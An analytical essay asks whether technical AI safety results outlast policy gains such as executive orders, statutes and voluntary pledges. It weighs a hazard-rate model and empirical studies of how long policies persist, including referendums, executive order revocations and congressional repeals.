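# The Reversibility of AI Policy Gains and the Accumulation of Technical Safety Results

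## The argument and the terms it uses

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do two kinds of work. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, detect when it doesn't, and limit the resulting harm. Policy workers try to change the laws, institutions and agreements under which companies build and release AI systems. Both kinds of work draw on the same donors and, to some extent, the same people. Anyone who gives money or chooses a career in the field therefore has to ask which kind of work would gain more from an extra dollar or year.

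Some people choose technical work because they expect it to last. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, less than fifteen months after Joe Biden signed it in October 2023. The Cato Institute described the order as the most comprehensive US policy on AI of its time. Safety papers from autumn 2023 are still available.

A *policy gain* is any law, order, institution, agreement or pledge that its supporters expect to make AI safer. A *technical result* is a published method, tool, dataset, test or finding meant to make AI systems safer. *Revocation* is the formal ending of a measure by the body that made it or that body's successor.

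### The argument in premises

The argument has no canonical statement. People tend to make it in a sentence or two, in passing, so the version below is a reconstruction that spells out the steps:

1. Governments and companies can revoke policy gains.
2. Technical results remain after publication, and later researchers build on them.
3. A contribution that lasts longer is worth more.
4. Therefore additional effort should go to technical work.

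In early 2025, participants in online discussions of AI safety came close to making this argument. They wrote that governance had lost most of its value and technical solutions had become more valuable, because the major powers were uninterested in safety and very capable AI was perhaps only a few years off. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay on the state of the field, gives some support to the claim about the major powers. It reports that the US administration had opposed or revoked many of the developments that had once looked promising for AI governance. But it also lists ambitious technical research among the disappointments, because work continued on several large research programmes and none had "paid off in a massive way".

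The contrast is older than AI, and the philosopher John Gray put it in general form in *An illusion with a future*, an essay against the idea of progress. Gray argues that science accumulates, so each generation knows more than the one before. He sees ethics and politics as practical skills that people have to learn afresh and easily lose, so their history shows "only recurring gain and loss". But he also argues that knowledge increases human power without making people any better at using it, and he counts the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the by-products of its growth. One can therefore accept Gray's asymmetry in full and still doubt that the more durable contribution does more good.

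The conclusion does not follow from the premises unless the two kinds of contribution also take about the same resources and do about as much good in each year that they last. A rule that bound every leading developer for three years could easily do more good than a technique that sat unread in an archive for thirty. The first premise is only that governments and companies *can* revoke policy gains, so the argument also needs an estimate of how often they do. Finally, "lasts" has to mean the same thing for a law as for a research finding, and checking this requires knowing what kinds of policy there are and who can end them.

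### Policy instruments and who can end them

The examples here are American, because the argument draws most of its force from American events.

An **executive order** is a written directive from the President to executive branch officials and agencies. Its legal force must come from the President's constitutional powers or from a power that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order stays in effect after the President who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority to do so changes or revokes it. A sitting President can revoke it alone, immediately and for any reason. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001,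 and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in January 2009.

Congress can also cancel an executive order that rests on power it has delegated, or refuse to fund it. It rarely cancels one, because a President who supports the order can veto the bill, and one who opposes it can revoke it without Congress. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders.

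**Agency guidance** covers policy statements, interpretive rules, letters and similar documents in which an agency explains how it interprets the law or plans to act. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016), written just after Trump's first election, cites as an example the Justice Department's decision not to enforce federal marijuana law in states that had legalised the drug. Guidance generally lacks the force of law. Agencies issue it without formal procedure, and a new President can tell agency heads to withdraw it just as informally.

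A **regulation**, or agency rule, has the force of law. An agency issues it under authority delegated by Congress, usually after "notice and comment": the agency publishes a proposal, gives the public generally thirty days or more to respond, and then issues a final text. Repeal must follow the same procedure. Agencies have sometimes tried to skip it by claiming "good cause", but the Congressional Research Service found that courts had typically rejected the claim. An injured party can also challenge the repeal in court, where the agency must give a reasoned analysis based on evidence in its record. Congress can end a rule more quickly by passing a law.

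These protections vary in practice, and some rules do not last long. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rules, which restricted exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded them in the spring of 2025, as the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* recounted.

A **statute** is a law passed by a legislature, and only a later statute can repeal it. Repealing a federal statute takes both houses of Congress and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A court can also strike a statute down if it conflicts with the Constitution. Congress can give an executive order the same protection by writing its terms into law. It did this with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, so a President who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute. State legislatures also pass AI statutes,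 which they can repeal and Congress can override. In the European Union, a "regulation" such as the AI Act is a law adopted by the Parliament and the member states' governments, so it is more like an American statute than an agency rule.

A **treaty** is a binding agreement between states. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, distinguishes two kinds of international agreement that the United States enters, treaties and executive agreements. In American usage, a treaty is the kind that needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Lawyers disagree about who can withdraw the country from one. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues against the conventional view that the President can do it alone. The Constitution does not directly address withdrawal, and the Supreme Court left the question undecided in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Congress has tried to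 settle the matter for NATO by statute. Sokol (2026), in *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, called this apparently the first law to forbid a President to leave a treaty unilaterally, and noted that courts have no directly controlling precedent for ruling on a violation.

A government can also stop complying with an international commitment before anyone settles its legal status. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* considered the nuclear deal with Iran, under which the United States had lifted sanctions. It concluded that, under domestic law, the President and Congress could reimpose the sanctions even if that broke international law.

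A **voluntary pledge** lasts as long as the party that made it wants to keep it. The most important pledges in AI are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unless a law prevents it, the company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* warned that industry-led standards could disappear at the whim of a few chief executives, and noted that Anthropic, a leading developer, had already overhauled its own.

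How easily a policy can be revoked depends heavily on the instrument. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, while a statute may outlast several governments that oppose it. The United States had no comprehensive federal statute on AI in early 2025, and the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* described its approach as "grounded in executive orders". The end of Executive Order 14110 is therefore good evidence about executive orders but much weaker evidence about policy in general.

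### Three layers of a policy gain

Even a single measure can end in one respect and continue in another. In *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, a study of European Union climate policy, Jordan and Moore treat instruments, programmes and goals as separate elements of a policy. They find that the EU has handled the tension between making policy last and letting it adapt by working back and forth across these elements. For AI policy, it helps to separate the legal text, the institution and the idea.

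The legal text is the wording that has force. Executive Order 14110 lost all of its force with one signature.

The institution is the body, staff or facility that a policy creates or relies on. Institutions can survive a direct order to close them. In his first week as president, Obama signed an executive order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. More than fifteen years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) noted that it was still open. An order to close an institution does not by itself provide the money, votes or alternative arrangements needed to close it.

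The idea in a measure is the definition, duty or procedure that a later measure can copy. Richards traces one example, White House control over agency rulemaking, through half a century of executive orders. Gerald Ford required agencies to issue statements on the inflationary impact of proposed regulations. Jimmy Carter replaced that with a duty to consider economic impact and identify alternatives. Ronald Reagan revoked Carter's order and told agencies to regulate only where the benefits to society outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton issued a new order that arguably eased the cost-benefit requirements but kept many of Reagan's basic features, and later Presidents amended the scheme and revoked one another's amendments. Agencies under both parties went on weighing the economic effects of their rules throughout, although a count of revocations would make this look like one of the least stable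 areas of American government.

AI policy ideas can also outlast the texts that contain them. The Stimson Center called Biden's revoked AI order a template for future executive action and expected Trump to restore some of it. Trump signed his own AI order on 2 June 2026, but it states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, as *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out.

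### Four senses in which a technical result can last

Technical results need the same treatment. Suppose a research team in 2023 publishes a detector, a small program trained on the internal activity of one language model, that flags answers likely to be false. The detector can last in four senses.

A technical safety result lasts **on record** if people can still find the paper and the code. This is almost guaranteed, because copies are stored in archives and on thousands of computers, and no company or government could recall them all.

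The result lasts as **a true finding** if the team's claims about the model it tested were correct and remain so. The paper will stay in the archive regardless, but the truth of its claims is less certain, because another group may discover that the detector had learned to recognise some accidental feature of the test questions.

A result lasts as **an applicable method** if it works on the models that people use now. A detector trained on one model's internals will not normally work unchanged on a model with different internals. Someone has to retrain it, and the approach may or may not carry over. *Obsolescence* is the loss of usefulness caused by such changes in AI systems, even though the result remains available and was true of the older systems. Differences in model size can limit a method's usefulness even when it is new. A reader commenting on *Have we already lost?* complained that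 most of the interesting or worrying behaviours of large models do not exist in the small ones that outside researchers can study.

A technical result lasts **in use** if developers run it. *Adoption* means regular use of a technique by the developers whose systems it was meant for, and publication alone does not bring it about. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* bases its case against the whole argument on this point ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). It states, "Safety research without regulation is optional." In its account, cautious companies adopt the techniques and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. That reasoning holds only for techniques that take extra time or reduce performance, because developers have their own reasons to adopt a method that also improves the product. When a technique does have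 those drawbacks, its value may depend on the policy that the argument treats as its competitor.

### What the argument compares

Comparing the end of Executive Order 14110 with the survival of a 2023 paper sets the most fragile layer of a policy gain, its legal force, against the most durable sense of a technical result, an archived copy. The order has also survived in an archive. The *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, still holds its full wording, and any legislator can borrow a definition from it. If lasting means staying in operation, the standard the order failed in January 2025, then a detector that no developer ever ran did not last at all.

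A fairer comparison would be between a rule in force and a technique in use, and between the ideas in a revoked measure and those in an obsolete paper. Technical work might still have the advantage, since a researcher can try an idea without anyone's vote, and ideas in computer science may well be easier to reuse than ideas in law. But that is a claim about how people reuse ideas, and the permanence of archives doesn't support it.

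Each premise rests on different evidence. The claim that governments and companies revoke policy gains can be checked against the legal histories of particular measures and statistical studies of how long laws, orders and agencies survive. Comparing the wording of old and new measures shows whether an idea survived after the measure containing it was revoked. The claim that technical results remain and accumulate can be checked against experiments that try older techniques on newer models, and against records of what developers use. Whether lasting longer makes a contribution more valuable can partly be calculated from how much good each contribution does per year and when the danger arrives, but it is also disputed, because a mistaken rule does more harm the longer it lasts. The conclusion about where to put extra effort also requires estimates of the money and effort each contribution takes.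 The main evidence for these is the judgement of practitioners, many of whom have already committed their careers to one answer.

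## A model of how long a gain lasts and what it is worth

A small model can separate the factors that determine how much durability is worth. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of how long any real law or technique lasts.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that a gain, either a policy in force or a technique in use, does an amount of good *b* in each year it operates. Suppose also that it has a constant *hazard rate* *h*, the chance per unit of time that a gain still operating will end. At a hazard rate of 0.3 a year, a policy has about a 26 per cent chance of ending in its first year and, if it survives, the same chance in its second. The chance is below 30 per cent because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking probability that the policy is still in force. The policy's average life is 1/*h*, or three years and four months.

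The chance that the gain still operates after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the expected benefit from the start to year *T* gives its expected value:

V = *b*(1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*

*T* is the number of years over which the benefit counts. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems in five years, and thinks safety work will matter little after that, would set *T* at 5.

Let *b* be 1 for both kinds of gain, so that a value of 1 means one full year of operation. Suppose the policy has a hazard rate of 0.3 and the technique has a rate of 0.1, which gives the technique an average life of ten years. Suppose also that developers use the technique from the day it comes out. These assumptions favor technical work.

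| | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (*h* = 0.3) | 1.50 | 2.59 | 3.33 |
| Technique used from the first day (*h* = 0.1) | 1.81 | 3.93 | 8.65 |
| Technique's value as a multiple of the policy's | 1.21 | 1.52 | 2.60 |

The technique lasts three times as long as the policy gain on average, but over two years it is worth only about a fifth more, because most of its extra life falls after those two years. Even with no time limit, it would be worth at most three times as much, which is the ratio of the two hazard rates. Durability therefore matters less the sooner the decisive period comes. This is awkward for the people who favoured technical work in early 2025, many of whom also thought very capable AI was only a few years off.

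This result assumes that the benefit builds up year by year. Some safety measures might matter at only one moment, for instance when a developer first trains a system that could escape the developer's control. If that moment comes in *T* years, the chance that the gain is still operating then is e^(−*hT*). At two years, the chance is 55 per cent for the policy and 82 per cent for the technique. At twenty years, it is 0.2 per cent for the policy and 14 per cent for the technique. Durability is worth far more in this version, although here too its advantage shrinks as the date gets closer.

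### Adoption and reinstatement

Few techniques go into use on the day they appear, and some never do. We can allow for this by multiplying the technique's value by the chance that developers adopt it. Over five years, a technique needs about a 66 per cent chance of immediate use to match the policy's value (2.59 divided by 3.93). It needs an 83 per cent chance over two years and a 38 per cent chance over twenty.

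Delay reduces the value more. A technique with a 30 per cent chance of adoption, which developers would start to use two years after publication, is worth 0.78 over five years, less than a third of the policy's value. That figure counts obsolescence only from adoption. If AI systems are already moving away from the technique during the two-year delay, the value falls to 0.64.

The policy side of the model also needs a correction, because a revoked policy can be reinstated. Let *r* be the yearly rate of reinstatement. In the long run revocations and reinstatements balance, so the policy is in force *r*/(*r* + *h*) of the time. With *r* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.3, that is 40 per cent of the time. On average, the policy is in force for three years and four months, then out of force for five years. The American order about notices to contractors' employees followed this kind of pattern, changing under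 four successive presidents.

Reinstatement hardly matters over a short period. A policy that starts in force and can return at this rate is worth 3.10 over five years, less than the 3.93 of a technique in immediate use. Over twenty years it is worth 9.20, more than the technique's 8.65. But this comparison is unfair because researchers can also repair an obsolete technique. If they did so at the same rate of 0.2, the technique would be worth 14.44 over twenty years. The formula also gives a reinstated policy the same value as the original, although it may well be weaker.

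### Who can block a repeal

The rates *h* and *r* stand for political and scientific processes, and there is a body of theory about each. For policy, an obvious starting point is the number of veto points, the stages at which someone can stop a change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) instead counts "veto players", the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. A federal statute has three (the House, the Senate and the President), while an executive order effectively has one, the President of the day.

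A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the present situation. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of proposals that can pass but never enlarge it. The set also shrinks as the players' preferences move apart. A player whose preferences lie between those of the others makes no difference, since any change that suits the others suits it as well. Three separate bodies therefore protect a law less well when one party holds all of them, though Tsebelis thinks American parties are loose enough that the three never quite act as a single veto player.

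The European Union is an example of the effect. Its member governments had in practice decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The voting rule was not the only cause, since governments also wanted the single market at the time.

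Veto players protect the status quo. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) gives the example of public finances, where a country with many veto players will keep running high or low deficits, whichever it is used to. In AI policy, whatever makes a statute hard to repeal also makes it hard to pass, or to pass again, so *h* and *r* fall together in the model. If both fall to a tenth of their earlier values, to 0.03 and 0.02, the law is still in force 40 per cent of the time in the long run, but it now lasts 33 years on average and, once lost, takes an average of 50 years to return. Over the next five years, a law already in force would be worth 4.65, while the same law would be worth only 0.23 if Congress had not yet passed it. In early 2025 the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute, so its veto players mostly made it harder to pass one.

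### How a policy gains defenders and enemies

Veto players can block a repeal, but whether they want to depends partly on the policy's own effects. A policy can create groups, habits or investments that later strengthen or weaken support for it, which political scientists call *policy feedback*. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes how policies do this by giving people resources and incentives, and by supplying information and cues that affect how they interpret politics. Social Security, the American pension programme, did both: it gave older people money to defend and a stronger sense that their participation counted, and helped make them the country's most politically active age group.

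Pierson later added an economic reason for policies to last. Companies and individuals spend money to comply with a rule, learn to work with it, coordinate with others who follow it and plan on its continuing. The longer the rule stays in force, the more they lose by abandoning it. An AI company that has built a testing team to satisfy a law would gain less from repeal than it would have gained if the law had never passed, and it might want its competitors to keep bearing the same expense.

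If that is right, the hazard rate falls with age and the basic calculation undervalues policies that survive their first years. If the policy's hazard rate dropped from 0.3 to 0.1 after two years, its value over twenty years would rise from 3.33 to 6.08, but its value over five years would rise only from 2.59 to 2.93.

There are good reasons not to count on this. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argue that feedback is "contingent, conditional, and contested", and that scholars had mostly studied cases where it appeared. Their own cases include several where it did not:

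- The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible and the total funding had not grown. No one received enough to fight for it, and a few years later it disappeared into another funding stream.
- Social Security itself began badly. Workers paid the tax from 1937, but retirement benefits were not due until 1942. Congress had to bring the date forward to 1940 and make the payments more generous.
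- The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills as they were. Lobbyists used them to win new loopholes.
- Congress added drug coverage for older people to Medicare in 1988 and charged richer beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would pay the maximum, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

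AI safety rules resemble the weaker cases in that their benefits are spread thinly across the public and consist largely of accidents that don't happen, while their costs fall on a few rich, well-organised companies. Patashnik and Zelizer acknowledge that laws with diffuse benefits can still last, as airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act did, usually because the reform shifts institutions in favour of the general interest or gives service providers an income to protect. Firms that audit and test AI models might become such providers if a law gave them enough work for long enough. People had little time to come to depend on Executive Order 14110.

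These differences also affect which hazard rate is plausible. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a 1 per cent yearly chance of termination for young American spending programmes, far below the model's 0.3, but those programmes pay people who can then defend them. Such feedback may not be common even among policies that last. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study of referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support over time.

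Feedback can also be negative. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, uses "policy backlash" for widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in the policy status quo. One example is the consumer revolt against a 1970s rule that kept new cars from starting until the driver buckled up. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces such reactions to policies that impose losses, overreach or challenge existing arrangements. A rule that made AI developers delay a product could easily do all three.

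Patashnik thinks that backlash has spread for three reasons: the parties fight over more domestic issues, cultural change has unsettled some groups, and the federal government now acts in many more areas. The supporting evidence is a count of 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. The count peaked in the mid-1960s, when most of the articles concerned civil rights, and again in the late 2010s, when they covered health care, trade, immigration and many other subjects. One newspaper's vocabulary is a rough measure, since journalists may have come to like the word, but that would less easily explain the wider range of subjects.

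Backlash raises *h*, but often not by enough to end the policy. Patashnik notes that existing programmes remain difficult to dismantle even in a polarised country. Repeal also changes the status quo, so it can provoke its own backlash, which would raise *r*. Supporters can improve a measure's chances by removing the arrangements its opponents rely on. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that the reforms that last destroy an existing policy subsystem and change the political dynamic. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it included a *sunset clause*, which ends something on a set date, to abolish the board that had shielded them from competition. It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI safety, where a rule's opponents are often the companies it is supposed to govern.

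### Whether research accumulates

The case for giving technical work a lower hazard rate rests on the nature of knowledge. The standard account in economics comes from Paul Romer, and Jones (2019) explains it in *Paul Romer*. A machine or an hour of a surgeon's time is "rival" because only one person can use it at once, whereas ideas are "nonrival". Any number of people can use Pythagoras's theorem at the same time, and using it does not wear it out.

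Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *X* all rival inputs such as workers and equipment, and *Y* output, so that *Y* = F(*A*, *X*). A factory owner can double output by building a second, identical factory, without having to invent the product again. Doubling *X* alone therefore doubles *Y*, and doubling *A* as well more than doubles it if more knowledge is useful.

For AI safety, this is an excellent reason to value techniques, but it has more to do with *b* than with *h*. A second developer can adopt a published technique without taking anything from the first, so the yearly benefit can grow with every company that uses it. The argument doesn't imply that the technique will work on next year's models. The same equation also shows why adoption matters so much. If output is proportional to the rival inputs, even the best idea produces nothing without them. A detector for false answers needs engineers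 and computing power before it protects anyone, and more of both each time somebody retrains it for a new model.

The wording of a law is also nonrival, since a legislature can copy a definition of "frontier model" from another country's statute and leave the original intact. Technical results and the ideas in policies are therefore alike in this respect, and both differ from things like an agency's staff and budget. Being nonrival doesn't guarantee that an idea will last. Jones points out that patents can restrict the use of ideas, and that people can forget ideas and have to reinvent them, as happened with Roman concrete.

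Archives make forgetting less likely, but research can lose its use without being forgotten. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how this happens, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises. In his account, a science alternates between "normal science" and revolutions. During normal science, researchers share a "paradigm" of theories, instruments and model solutions, and solved puzzles accumulate. When too many troublesome results resist explanation, a revolution may replace the paradigm. Some earlier achievements do not survive the change, and scientists may be unable to explain something that their predecessors had explained. Philosophers call this "Kuhn-loss".

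Kuhn thought that after a scientific revolution, the new paradigm must keep much of the old one's problem-solving power and solve most of the puzzles that defeated it. He later specified that it must keep nearly all of the old paradigm's power to solve quantitative problems, but may lose some of its qualitative explanations. He thought the number and importance of solved puzzles increase overall.

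That reassurance may not carry over to AI. A *change of paradigm* here means a shift in how leading AI systems are built or trained that breaks assumptions behind earlier research. Kuhn's scientists compare paradigms by how well each one solves the field's problems, so they have a reason to ask what they would lose by switching. AI developers choose a new kind of system mainly because it is more capable or cheaper to run, so they may not find out which safety techniques have stopped working until after they switch. The losses could be larger than in Kuhn's cases.

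A change of paradigm can also make many techniques obsolete at once. Suppose ten techniques are in use, each with a hazard rate of 0.1. If they become obsolete independently, the chance that all ten are gone within five years is about 1 in 11,000. If only a change of paradigm that defeats them all can make them obsolete, the chance is 39 per cent. The formula gives the same expected value in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference. Policies can also be lost together, since a new President can revoke a predecessor's orders in a single day. Technical work is safer in this respect only if its methods rest on different assumptions about how AI systems work.

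### What the model leaves out

A policy and a technique can each determine the other's value, but the calculation values them separately. *Alignment Tax* explains one way this dependence arises. The "tax" is the performance a developer gives up by making a system aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum at which an aligned system would be useless. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses: developers can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

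Suppose a safety technique reduces a model's performance by 10 per cent, and a company will accept a loss of only 4 per cent. A law with penalties raises the loss the company will accept to 7 per cent, and research reduces the loss the technique causes to 6 per cent. The company adopts the technique only if both happen. Neither contribution has any value alone, so any formula that values them separately and adds the results is wrong.

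The hazard rates are also linked. If Congress repealed the law in this example, the company would drop the technique, even though nothing about AI had changed. If research brought the cost down to 3 per cent, the company would keep using the technique after a repeal and would have less reason to lobby for one. A law can also lose its value without being repealed if it requires a test that no longer works on current models.

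The other large omission is the size of *b*. Setting it at 1 for both gains isolated the effect of durability, but real benefits will differ, perhaps enormously. A policy that did 1.52 times as much good a year as the technique would match it over five years, and one that did three times as much would match it over any period. The difference could be larger in either direction. A law that binds every leading developer could do far more good than a technique that one company runs on one product, and a method that makes all models more honest could do far more than a symbolic pledge. *b* can also be negative. A mistaken rule or a technique that gives false assurance does more harm the longer it lasts, so a high hazard rate is then an advantage, and being able to change course is valuable.

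## Statistical studies of how long policies and institutions last

Economists and political scientists have measured how long real policies, agencies and organisations last, and most of their figures imply much lower hazard rates than the model's 0.3 a year. The figures vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things as the end of a policy.

### Close referendums in American states

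Counting how many old policies are still in force would exaggerate the effect of passing them. A state that adopts a popular policy will probably keep it because it is popular, and might well have adopted it a few years later if the first attempt had failed. Campaigners need to know how much passing a policy raises the chance that it will be in force decades later.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity in *Persistence in Policy* to estimate how much passing a measure changes the chance that the policy is in force years later. When a measure needs half the votes to pass, one that gets 50.5 per cent becomes law and one that gets 49.5 per cent doesn't, even though public support for them is almost the same and an accident such as the weather on polling day could have changed either result. The researcher plots each measure's share of the vote against whether the policy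 was in force, for example, twenty years later, then fits one line to the measures just below the threshold and another to those just above it. Public support changes smoothly across the threshold, so the gap between the lines at that point is the effect of passage.

Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that had gone to a referendum since 1900 and finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so in the first few years or decades, and the gap closed much more slowly after that.

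The 80 per cent figure is the relevant one for revocation. If that share of policies were still in force after a century, a constant hazard rate would be about 0.25 per cent a year, less than a hundredth of the rate in the model. The 40 per cent figure matters just as much for deciding where to put effort, because it means that about half of the winning policies still in force would have been in force anyway. Freitas-Groff put the half-life of a policy change at about 50 years and thought that passage adds at least 100 years in force on average. Organisations that compare charitable projects by cost-effectiveness had typically assumed about five years.

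Supporters who lose narrowly often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on land conservation and found that places where a measure just failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one just passed. These later attempts shrink the apparent effect of winning the first vote, and when Freitas-Groff adjusted for them, the estimated effect of a successful campaign rose to around 60 percentage points.

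Freitas-Groff found that persistence mostly differed little between kinds of policy. Neither a policy's impact, rated on a five-point scale, nor official forecasts of its cost predicted persistence, and its subject and political orientation made little difference. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, since states often repeal those. In a simulation, persistence after a century was about 25 per cent lower for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually anyway.

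Policies persisted less when they directly affected many people or when newspapers had covered them heavily before the election campaign. Freitas-Groff's explanation for persistence is that public interest in a measure is unusually high when it reaches the ballot and then fades, leaving few people who care enough to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed.

Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in Congress, in state legislatures and in referendums abroad, although the samples for Congress and other countries were much smaller and covered shorter periods. One difference that is important for AI is that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and rejected taxes did much the same. Winning the first time may therefore matter less where legislators can bargain over the strength of a measure. The study has too few cases in any one field to show whether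 pollution rules, for instance, differ from the general pattern. It also records only whether a policy or some version of it was in effect, not whether the policy did any good.

### Executive orders

Executive orders end much sooner than policies that voters approved, as one would expect, since a president can revoke an order alone. Even so, most orders are never revoked.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates the risk of revocation at each age and can include orders still in force. Orders were more likely to be revoked when later presidents disagreed with the president who signed them. They were also more likely to be revoked when the signing president's party had controlled Congress, perhaps because such a president had less need to compromise.

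Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in these data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust. They could make most of the other political effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing the control variables. One reason is that revocations come in batches. In 1986 a single order by Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier ones, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data.

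They therefore used a simpler measure, whether an order survived the next full presidential term. About 11 per cent of orders did not. A successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation by about 4.5 percentage points. Orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked, because revoking them achieves less.

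One of their cases shows how little a revocation can change. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. The forces complied within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment. In Michigan the vehicles became targets at a National Guard facility. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the amount of such equipment in circulation did not rise. Orders with effects this hard to undo were a majority until the early 1950s but have been about one in five since the Reagan years.

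Other counts differ widely on how often presidents reverse or alter executive orders. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508, or 12 per cent. But it lists no president with more than 64 reversals, so it must leave out most of Reagan's batch. *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript, gives the highest figure, finding that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders in more than one group. An amendment may strengthen an order or correct a trivial detail, so the 50 per cent figure overstates the loss.

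The revocation of Executive Order 14110 was unusual by any of these counts. Good Authority found that only 5 per cent of reversals came in a president's first 30 days, and Trump revoked the AI order on his first day. Yet most executive orders are routine, and the few that set policy on disputed questions "keep changing", as Good Authority put it. Jimmy Carter replaced Richard Nixon's order on official secrecy with a more open one, Reagan tightened the rules, Bill Clinton loosened them, George W. Bush asserted more presidential control over records, and Obama revoked Bush's order. The AI order also set policy on a disputed question, so the average for all orders is a poor guide to how likely it was to last.

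Political conditions can still protect a contested order. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or strong public disapproval. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which an order can also last by strengthening a weak interest group enough to soften later opposition. Neither mechanism was likely to protect the AI order, since Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress and the order had had little time to strengthen such a group.

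### Statutes and spending programmes

The US government keeps no list of repealed laws, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, compiled one from old newspapers and reference books. The full paper, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years.

Repeals came in bursts. They were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, because it had a backlog of laws it wanted to undo. The two conditions reinforced each other. For Republicans in 1995, who had just taken both houses after decades as the usual minority, a one-standard-deviation rise in unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal (an increase of 208 per cent). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous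 decade, greater unity had no effect. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

Ragusa had earlier tracked the landmark laws of 1951 to 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) reports that the risk of repeal rose until about ten years after passage and then fell steadily. A law counts as repealed if at least one of its provisions is repealed, which makes long laws look fragile. Ragusa guessed that the Affordable Care Act had 1,300 provisions and estimated a 52 per cent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one of them if Republicans won only the House.

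Republicans won only the House in 2010, and in 2011 Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act's requirement that businesses file tax forms for many more of their suppliers, which some Democrats also wanted to drop. In 2017, with control of both chambers and the presidency, Republicans tried to repeal the whole law, failed, and instead reduced the penalty for being uninsured to zero. Ragusa's statistics would count the 2011 change as a repeal but not the reduction of the penalty, although the penalty mattered far more to the law's design.

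Repealing a law is harder than passing one, even though the formal steps are the same. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that over a 60-year period, repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that the sponsors of a new law can adjust its contents and trade favours until they have a majority. Sponsors of a repeal have much less to trade, because legislators are choosing between the existing law and the situation before it.

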